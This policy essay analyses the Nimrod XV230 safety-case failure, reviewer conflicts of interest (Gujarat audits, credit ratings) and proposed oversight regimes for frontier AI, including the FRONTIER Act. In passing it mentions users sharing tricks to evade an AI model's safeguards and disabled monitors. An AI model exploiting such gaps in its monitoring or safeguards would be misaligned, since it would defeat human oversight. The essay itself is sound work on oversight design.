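Rules about evidence and argument help only if somebody reads the safety case closely. Officials and advisers accepted the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, without reading it closely. The case listed a fire hazard but left it unresolved, and in 2006 a fire of that kind killed fourteen people.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan. Soon after it refuelled in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure, and within two minutes the camera operator reported flames on the starboard side. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning another pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. Charles Haddon-Cave explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles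 & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, led the official inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), after two years' work. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Engineers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling pack to it in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989.

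### What the ministry accepted

The Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod had been in service for almost 33 years. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod team, which managed support for the fleet, completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of the safety case at £400,000.

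BAE was supposed to identify the hazards, assess them and show how to control them. It left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified". A hazard could have both labels, as did H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE misled its customer at the 2004 handover meetings. It gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task and that they could sign it off. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

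QinetiQ's representative at the meeting had been inadequately briefed, and QinetiQ later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and had not read the reports carefully. The team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took no part in this, and very few knew the safety case existed.

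On these findings, BAE's deceit worked only because the ministry's team and QinetiQ were neglectful. BAE's own work still showed the hazards as open, so anyone who read it closely should have noticed them.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), published the day after the review, BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, took full responsibility for them and apologised. It did not address the finding that it had deliberately kept the number of open hazards from its customer. Two weeks later, a questioner asked BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, about the accident after his lecture on ethical leadership. He replied that the review had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by CAAT, which campaigns against the arms trade and is critical of BAE.

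Olver's reply does not refute the finding, because 19 people could easily include everyone who ran the work. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that the inquiry interviewed hundreds of witnesses in all and studied many thousands of documents. BAE also told reporters that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. There is some doubt about where the fuel came from, but H73 concerned the duct that ignited it, and BAE had left that hazard open.

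### Why nobody looked

Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for thirty years. On that assumption, the safety case could only confirm that the aircraft was safe, so the work became a search for documents.

The thirty-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so by 2004 the aircraft had flown in its dangerous form for about fifteen years. Fifteen years without such a fire can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fleet-wide chance of fire above about 18% a year. The RAF had also begun to use its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s, so part of the record came from years of lighter use. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to regard as normal.

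The ministry was in effect buying a document. Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases were often so long because consultants could point to a thick report to justify their invoices. An engineer who spent two weeks inspecting the fuselage might have only a page of notes to show for it. Finding a serious hazard would also have caused trouble for the ministry, which needed its Nimrods over Iraq and Afghanistan.

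Auditors might have corrected this, but those who checked military safety cases tended to examine how people had produced a case rather than what it said. Such an auditor checks whether the hazard log has an entry for each hazard and whether the right person signed it, and H73 had a signed entry.

The ministry's team was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a target to cut military logistics costs by 20% in five years. The team's leader said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of supervision above him. In 1998 reviewers had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, and officials dismissed the warning as emotive crew-room talk. Haddon-Cave thought the cuts partly explained, but did not excuse, the failures of the individuals he criticised.

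Some critics think Haddon-Cave began the story too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaigner's website, traces the decline to a policy of January 1988 and accuses him of disregarding audits that showed it. If the critics are right, the cuts after 1998 made an existing problem worse, and reversing them would not have been enough. Their objection concerns why the ministry was such a weak customer, and it does not affect the account of the handover meetings.

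### Confidence from work that could not find the fault

The Nimrod safety case gave the people who relied on it assurance that it did not justify. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call it probative blindness when a safety activity does this. In the clearest cases, the activity could not have revealed a problem even if there was one, but people feel more confident after it. Rae and Alexander find probative blindness in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

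A review that only checks paperwork can leave an authority far too confident that a system is safe. Suppose 70% of systems are safe, and a review passes all of those along with 95% of the unsafe ones, because the reviewers only check that each section is present. After a pass, the chance that a system is safe is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95), or 71%, one percentage point higher than before the review. If officials believe that the review catches four in five unsafe systems, they will put the chance at 92%.

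The reviewers in this example may believe in their work as much as the officials do. They could discover the weakness in their review by writing down beforehand which finding would make them reject the safety case. If they can't name one, the review has no value as evidence. An authority could also plant serious errors in a practice safety case and count how many the reviewers find. If a team finds only one in ten, its approval of a real safety case should not raise anybody's confidence by much.

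### Twelve shortcomings and seven traps

The Nimrod case was not unusual. Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings that he found in a significant share of the ministry's safety cases.

Four of the problems concern the document itself. Safety cases were too long and repetitive, their language was obscure, they cost more than the risks warranted, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The last problem does the most harm, because a reviewer who has a week to assess 500 hazards that appear equally important will probably spend little time on a catastrophic one.

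The ministry also had the wrong people writing the safety cases. It routinely hired consultants who might never have visited an aircraft of the type they were describing, and who called the paperwork "bumpf". The people who flew and repaired the aircraft contributed little or nothing. For older aircraft, the consultants dug out decades-old design documents and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age and wear.

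The remaining shortcomings concern the purpose of the cases. Their writers aimed at compliance and tended to give the customer the answer it wanted. They argued that the aircraft was safe rather than asking why it might not be, which invites confirmation bias. Auditors checked the process, and the finished case went unused. Few of these habits involve an intention to deceive, but all of them can help a case win approval without making the aircraft safer.

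Officials could have read much of this before BAE finished the Nimrod safety case. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision, which killed 31 people in west London, reported in 2001, the year BAE began the work. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway inspector who told Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Senior executives told the inquiry that they had been surprised by how much employees could contribute. Another witness complained that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

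Haddon-Cave also recommends Tim Kelly's article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which describes seven traps for people who write safety cases. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Trap | What goes wrong | How it might look in the case for M |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic case | Writers excuse a flaw because a redesign would cost too much | "The filter misses some attack code, but few customers will ask for it" |
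| Document-centric view | The team's goal is to produce a document | Managers measure progress in finished pages |
| Approximation to the truth | Writers smooth over rough edges | The case states that engineers have dealt with every known hazard, and cites a log with 30 open entries |
| Prescriptive case | Routine detail replaces the argument | Last year's headings with this year's scores |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the case again | Engineers give M a new tool without checking what the case assumed |
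| Imbalance of skills | Nobody has the skill to challenge the writers | The authority's only expert on elicitation has left for a developer |
| Illusion of pictures | A large coloured diagram inspires confidence | A chart of 300 boxes has nothing to support the step from "failed our tests" to "cannot do it" |

Kelly thought the biggest trap was the document-centric view, which is hard to avoid when safety cases need approval. The authority can only accept what a developer has filed, so the developer will always have a deadline for producing a document.

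### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, provided it slimmed them down and brought them in-house (22.1). Each type of aircraft would have a single concise case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks, and the regulator would own the case. The ministry would rename safety cases "Risk Cases" (22.2), as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The regulator or the armed services would write them instead of industry (22.3), and the people who operate and maintain the aircraft would have a major part in the work (22.4). The ministry would rewrite its rules so that every case was succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite, or "SHAPED" (22.5).

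He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Kelly at the University of York that a case should argue that people have the risks under control, and should point out where they do not yet. This lets a writer report an open hazard as a finding, when it would be an embarrassment in a case that has to show the system is safe.

The government accepted almost all of the review's recommendations and in 2010 set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. ONR, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees offshore oil and chemical plants, asked the organisations it regulated whether the same thing could happen to them, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

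The old habits persisted after the reforms. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still calls the documents safety cases, and concedes that "all too often" they are simply stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim. The authority's auditors found that people did not properly understand how to develop or use a good case, especially while the ministry was buying new aircraft. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) describes similar problems with the British Army's Ajax armoured vehicle: assurance work that no longer reflected how soldiers used the vehicle, feedback that did not get through, and a recurrence of the failure in November 2025.

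### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable if people use them properly, but researchers have barely tested whether they work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, describe the evidence as poor. They cite a 2016 study for the Health Foundation, a British charity, in which Mark Sujan and colleagues pointed out the lack of evaluation. The main study of effectiveness since then, from 2017, relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Most other accounts are anecdotes about large projects that went well.

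Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of most safety work, because major accidents are rare and no company will build the same plant twice to compare methods. They think the useful comparison is between safety cases and whatever else a company could do with the money. According to Human Factors 101, consultants charged more than £3 million for a second Nimrod safety case, enough to pay for a great deal of inspection.

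Supporters of safety cases rely most on evidence from the North Sea. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore installations in 1992, after the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, observes that major accidents used to recur there and have since stopped. That is encouraging but not conclusive. If major accidents had previously happened once every fifteen years on average, there would be about a 14% chance of having none between 1992 and 2021 even if nothing had improved. Much else also changed after Piper Alpha, including which body regulated the industry. The Vectra review that Wilkinson cited is not conclusive either, because it covered only perceived benefits. In 2011 the American law professor Rena Steinzor argued against importing the British offshore regime into the United States.

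Zotov also describes a difference in timing that may explain some of the contrast with the Nimrod. An offshore operator writes its safety case at the design stage and uses the analysis to change the design. BAE wrote the Nimrod's safety case after the aircraft had been flying for three decades, when any change would have been expensive and unwelcome.

The Nimrod provides some evidence in favour of safety cases. Even a badly run exercise listed the fatal hazard under its own number. Haddon-Cave concluded, though nobody can prove it, that with proper skill and care the people involved would have dealt with the hazard and XV230 would not have been lost. After the hazard was identified, nobody assessed it properly and others accepted the work unread, and rules can help prevent both failures.

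On this evidence, a safety case probably helps if engineers write it early enough to change the design and somebody competent challenges it. Otherwise it may do harm by wasting money and giving people unwarranted confidence.

### From an old aircraft to a new model

A new frontier model has no thirty-year record to make people complacent, but its developer may rely on the shorter records of earlier models in the same way. Suppose the model before M was on sale for a year and nobody used it to break into a hospital. With 95% confidence, that one year rules out only a yearly chance of such a break-in above 95%. Yet "we have released six models without a serious incident" sounds reassuring, and engineers who have heard it often will approach the seventh safety case with much the same complacency as the ministry brought to the Nimrod's.

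The ministry both bought the safety case and operated the aircraft, and it needed the fleet in the air. XV230 would almost certainly have kept flying while people worked on the case, so little seemed to depend on what they wrote. Under an approval regime, the launch depends on the case, which should make people read it more carefully but also gives the developer a far stronger reason to conceal an open hazard than BAE had. BAE's handover fee was a few hundred thousand pounds, while M should earn $3 billion in its first year.

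Requiring approval also changes whom a safety case is written to convince. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, saw a safety case as an operator's way of demonstrating to itself that its activities are safe. An operator with that aim has reason to do more work when it finds a gap in the argument, but one that needs to convince an authority can reword a paragraph instead.

Haddon-Cave's advice to make safety cases home-grown needs the most adjustment. For the Nimrod, it meant moving the work from the manufacturer to the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, who knew how it behaved in use and whose lives depended on it. A frontier developer both builds and runs its models, so if the case is home-grown, the seller writes it. As Kelly (2011) notes in *Safety Cases*, the writers still know more about the product than the regulator does, but they are no longer the people who would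 be hurt. For example, if M helps somebody shut down a hospital, the harm falls on patients who have never heard of the safety case.

An authority can recover some of what is missing by hearing from the people who correspond to the ground crew at Kinloss. Inside the company, these are the engineers on night duty who deal with alarms, the staff who investigate abuse, and the support workers who read complaints. They may know that customers share a trick for getting round M's safeguards, or that a monitor has been off since March because it kept crashing. Outside the company, they include the people who defend hospital networks. A rule that the case must have comments from named people in both groups attached would give the authority information that the company's policy team might not have.

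Haddon-Cave's other safeguard, that the regulator should own the case, won't work for AI until authorities have much more expertise. An authority could still keep its own register of each developer's risks and carry every open hazard over from one application to the next. The developer then couldn't drop an inconvenient hazard by starting a new document.

Developers can also outsource their thinking to a language model. If the model drafts the case from a folder of test results, the company may get three hundred competent pages that no engineer had to think through. BAE needed years to produce its paperwork, which limited how much of it anyone had to read.

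### When a developer files every few weeks

Having to file safety cases repeatedly would make paper safety more likely. Suppose M's company has to file one for every large training run and every release, perhaps twenty a year. Its staff will start each one by copying the last. Whenever a reviewer asks a question, they will add a paragraph so that the next safety case already answers it, and nobody will dare to delete that paragraph later because a reviewer once asked for it.

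If a safety case starts at 100 pages and grows by 15% with each filing, it reaches 405 pages after ten more filings. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend 24 minutes on each page of the first version and about 6 minutes on each page of the last. The added pages are also the least likely to matter, since they address old questions.

Reviewers and companies also become less careful when serious new hazards are rare. If one safety case in twenty contains such a hazard, a conscientious reviewer has about a 60% chance of reading ten in a row that contain none. She then learns from experience that close reading is a waste of time. The company's writers learn the same about careful writing, and a manager who has seen ten cases accepted will set the launch date on the assumption that the eleventh will be accepted too.

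Familiarity also helps, because a team that has written many safety cases knows where earlier ones were weak, and a reviewer who knows the standard text can go directly to what is new. The authority could therefore let a developer file a short list of changes instead of a full case. But a reviewer who relies on such lists can miss a risk that several changes create together. The Nimrod's three modifications were each modest and made years apart, and the risk came from fuel and hot metal ending up close together. A reviewer who saw only the latest change each time could have approved all three. With AI, the changes might be a longer memory, then a browsing tool, then permission to run programs unattended. After every few lists of changes, someone should examine the whole system again as if it were new.

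An authority can also reduce the number of filings by letting one safety case cover a series of similar training runs within stated limits on computing power and ability. A developer would need a new case only to go beyond those limits. Developers would then try to stay just inside the limits on paper, but reviewers would have time to check whether they had actually done so.

### Rules against paper safety

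A short safety case is easier to read and harder to hide things in. The authority could limit the argument to, say, thirty pages, with the evidence in separate files that reviewers can open. Lord Cullen suggested something similar for the railways, where he thought a safety case need only explain the methods and state where to find the details. Developers could game a page limit by leaving out the embarrassing parts and claiming they lacked space. The first page should therefore give the number of hazards still open, describe the worst of them, and name whoever decided that the company could accept each one. The Nimrod handover meetings would have gone very differently if the first page of the safety case had stated that 40% of the hazards were still open.

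Each serious hazard also needs a named owner who is senior enough to delay a launch. The ministry gave the Nimrod project to a relatively junior person, who was in a poor position to tell a large contractor that its work was unfinished. The authority should likewise have a named reviewer state which parts of the case they read and which evidence they opened. QinetiQ's staff might have hesitated to sign a statement that they had read BAE's reports. Named owners who fear blame may write defensively and make the case longer again, but the page limit helps to contain that.

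An expiry date keeps a safety case from going unreviewed while the system changes. The case for M already expires after twelve months. But a developer may renew a case by changing only the date, and events may undermine the case before it expires. In November 2004, soon after the handover meetings, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to Human Factors 101, Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, but nobody considered what it meant for the safety case. Acceptance should therefore also lapse after certain events, such as a failed safeguard, the addition of a new tool or a serious incident at another developer with a similar model. Companies would dispute whether an event qualified, so the authority needs to list the events beforehand and decide for itself whether one has occurred.

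The easiest of these rules to apply is to question staff without warning. An inspector picks five people at random from those who run M and asks each which hazards worry them most, what the safety case assumes about their job, and what they would do if that assumption failed. If half of the staff have never heard of the safety case, the chance that all five have heard of it is about 3%. An inspector asking such questions at RAF Kinloss would have found within a morning that the Nimrod safety case had no connection with the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

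A company can coach its staff to recite the right answers, and probably will after the first inspection. Inspectors can make coaching less useful by asking staff to demonstrate what they say. Haddon-Cave suggests questions such as "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?". If the safety case for M relies on an engineer shutting the model down within ten minutes of an alarm, the inspector can set off the alarm and time the shutdown. Training the night shift to pass this test makes the system safer, which most audit preparation doesn't do.

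## Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Reading the whole safety case, repeating tests and questioning staff help only if the reviewer is willing to report bad news. A reviewer chosen and paid by the developer loses money by reporting it, so the developer tends to get favourable reports without offering a bribe or asking for a favour.

### How honest reviewers become lenient

Suppose five firms hold licences to review safety cases, and the case for M has a weakness that careful reviewers would disagree about. Each firm judges honestly and independently, and has a 30% chance of finding the weakness acceptable. If the authority picked a firm at random, M's company would get a favourable report 30% of the time. But the company can talk to all five before it hires one, and the chance that at least one finds the weakness acceptable is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This can happen without anyone lying, and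 the company may sincerely believe that it hired the firm that understood its technology best.

The prospect of repeat business adds to the effect. Suppose a review earns the firm $2 million a year, and the company renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after an unfavourable one. A firm that always reports favourably can expect another $18 million from this client, and one that never does can expect $2 million. Even if no partner works this out, after five years the lenient firms will still have 59% of their original clients and the strict firms 3%, so most new reviewers will learn the job at a lenient firm.

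A reviewer can also please a client by doing less work. If both reviewer and client expect a favourable report, careful testing only adds to the price, and a reviewer that skips it can underbid the others.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different rules can change this behaviour comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that the plant hires and pays. The safeguards were strict on paper. The state's pollution board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

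The price of an audit suggested that the safeguards were not working. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, then roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

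With the board's help, the researchers changed the rules for some plants in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones for comparison. The new rules had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- Fixed pay from a common pool: the auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
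- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

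Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, but 59% were above it in the back-checks.

Someone inventing a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, because it passes and draws less attention than one that looks too good. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checks found, perhaps because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading. Under the old rules, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that the plant complied.

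Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But 39% of the auditors' dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme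 readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. If an authority never acted on bad reports, honest reviewers would probably have much less effect.

### Which part did the work

The experiment introduced random assignment, pay from a common pool and back-checks together, and auditors' fees nearly doubled at the same time. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the results cannot show whether random assignment works without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment.

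There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and surprise back-checks. Pay for accuracy began a year after the rest, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Something else could have changed at the same time, but Duflo and colleagues found no such jump at the comparison plants. Near the end of the study, auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such plants.

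The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take the higher fee and still invent them. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor still has reason not to measure. An authority hoping for Gujarat's results should therefore adopt all the parts together.

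The auditors' bias in the experiment evidently depended on their incentives. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This offers some hope, because Max Bazerman and colleagues had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

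Back-checks work for dust measurements because two people who measure the same chimney within a fortnight should get similar results. Some of the work on M's safety case can be checked in the same way. A second party can rerun the 200 hacking exercises, check whether a monitor was on in March, or ask which files the reviewer opened. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But two honest experts may disagree about whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit M's abilities. If an authority paid reviewers for matching a second opinion on such questions, the reviewers would learn to guess the second expert's opinion.

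How often a reviewer works also affects how well back-checks deter errors. Gujarat's auditors took many readings, so a 20% back-check rate soon affected them. A reviewer of frontier models might complete only two reviews a year. If the authority back-checked one review in five, that reviewer would have a 26% chance of going three years without a back-check. The authority would do better to check part of every review. If a reviewer had wrongly confirmed six of 30 factual claims, a second party checking five of the 30 at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one error.

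### Car inspections and credit ratings

Competition between reviewers can make them more lenient. In many American states, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and drivers choose the garage. In 2002, Thomas Hubbard found that drivers in California were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle tests by more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so they could not compete freely on price, but they could attract customers by being lenient. The study was observational, and garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways, but the loss of failed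 customers is consistent with garages competing for drivers who wanted a pass.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave that rating to about 30 securities every working day, and 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year were eventually downgraded.

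Honest mistakes could explain many of those downgrades, since few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite point more directly to the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

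More competition among credit rating agencies did not help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch, a third agency, gained business, the two established agencies gave companies higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

M's company would have more power over its reviewer than a driver has over a garage. A garage that fails one car loses one customer out of thousands. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a reviewer that loses one as a client may lose a quarter of its income.

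### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most developed American plan for AI reviewers is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By September it had gone no further.

The bill would create two kinds of outside examination. Under the first, developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the auditor's pay depend on the results.

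The second is stricter and applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally. Developers could release a model without waiting for the IVO's report, so this is not an approval regime, but an approval regime would create much the same relationship between developer and reviewer.

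Several of the bill's rules would make gaming harder. The IVO has to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes to the finished report before officials see it. The bill does not, however, stop the IVO and the developer from discussing drafts. The developer has to give the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, and the report has to describe any material limit on that access. A named partner at the IVO has to sign to certify that the report omits nothing material.

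The developer publishes a version of the report within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information, but must explain what it removed and why. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry.

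But the developer still chooses and pays its IVO. The clause that separates pay from results covers the yearly compliance auditor, while for IVOs the bill leaves the matter to conflict-of-interest rules that the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write. A similar clause for IVOs would not solve the problem in the earlier example, where the firm's fee this year is $2 million whatever it reports and the $16 million difference comes entirely from future contracts. The Under Secretary could reduce this difference by requiring long contracts or by making developers justify a change of IVO, but the bill requires neither.

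The standard that IVOs apply also leaves room for leniency, because it treats a developer's safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO's generous view of those benefits is a judgement and would be hard to prove dishonest, unlike a false reading such as an auditor in Gujarat writing 140 for a chimney emitting 300.

The bill's most useful provision may be the one that lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is close to a back-check, but to work like one, it should happen often and at random, and a different body should do it. The bill allows this but doesn't require it.

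### For and against competing verifiers

Supporters of such schemes argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes "regulatory markets", in which governments set the safety outcomes and license private regulators, and developers have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compares his own version to bank supervision. *Liability for misuse of models* describes Ball's scheme as one in which a government commission would license private standard-setters that had shown their independence from industry, and certification would be voluntary for developers.

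Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporations, including AI companies, has turned the idea into model legislation. It praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard without writing a testing method into law. Competing verifiers could then improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up in practice. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Fathom accepts that only government can set mandatory baselines for everyone.

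The critical essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, objects that under the bills and laws it discusses, developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead, so that insurers assess risks with their own money at stake.

Connecticut has gone furthest in practice. According to AI Frontiers, a law it enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. A company choosing among five IVOs could shop around, as M's company could in the earlier example. A similar California bill, SB 813, failed in 2026, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

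The threat of losing a licence keeps reviewers strict only if somebody regularly checks their work. Supporters can answer the evidence from garages by arguing that a verifier that became too lenient would lose its licence and with it all its clients. This should deter some leniency, but Gujarat's board could also strike off dishonest auditors, and 29% of readings were still false.

Waiting for failures would be far too slow a way to identify lenient verifiers. Suppose a lenient verifier lets the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise from 0.1% to 1%. It would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, while earning more than its stricter competitors. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, even if they have caused no disaster. An IVO can keep its licence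 by showing that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, which gives it a reason to document the faults it finds. But revocation depends on somebody other than the IVO discovering the fault.

Two supporters of competing verifiers, Ball and a member of Fathom, co-authored the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which also describes this conflict of interest. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, led the proposal, and co-authors did not have to endorse every claim in it. According to the proposal, auditing may turn into rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. Separating pay from results is not enough, because an auditor may still think that future work or access depends on a favourable report.

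AVERI's proposal would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and would set standard contract terms, so that companies could not shop for the easiest terms. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and developers would face a cooling-off period. No single client should provide too much of an audit firm's income. Other professions set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which a firm that audits only frontier developers may be unable to meet.

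The proposal lists other sources of funding, including insurers, an industry levy, business customers and a regulator-run fund. It recommends none of them, because evidence on how well they work is limited, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that this had begun with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Under the publication terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it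 can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

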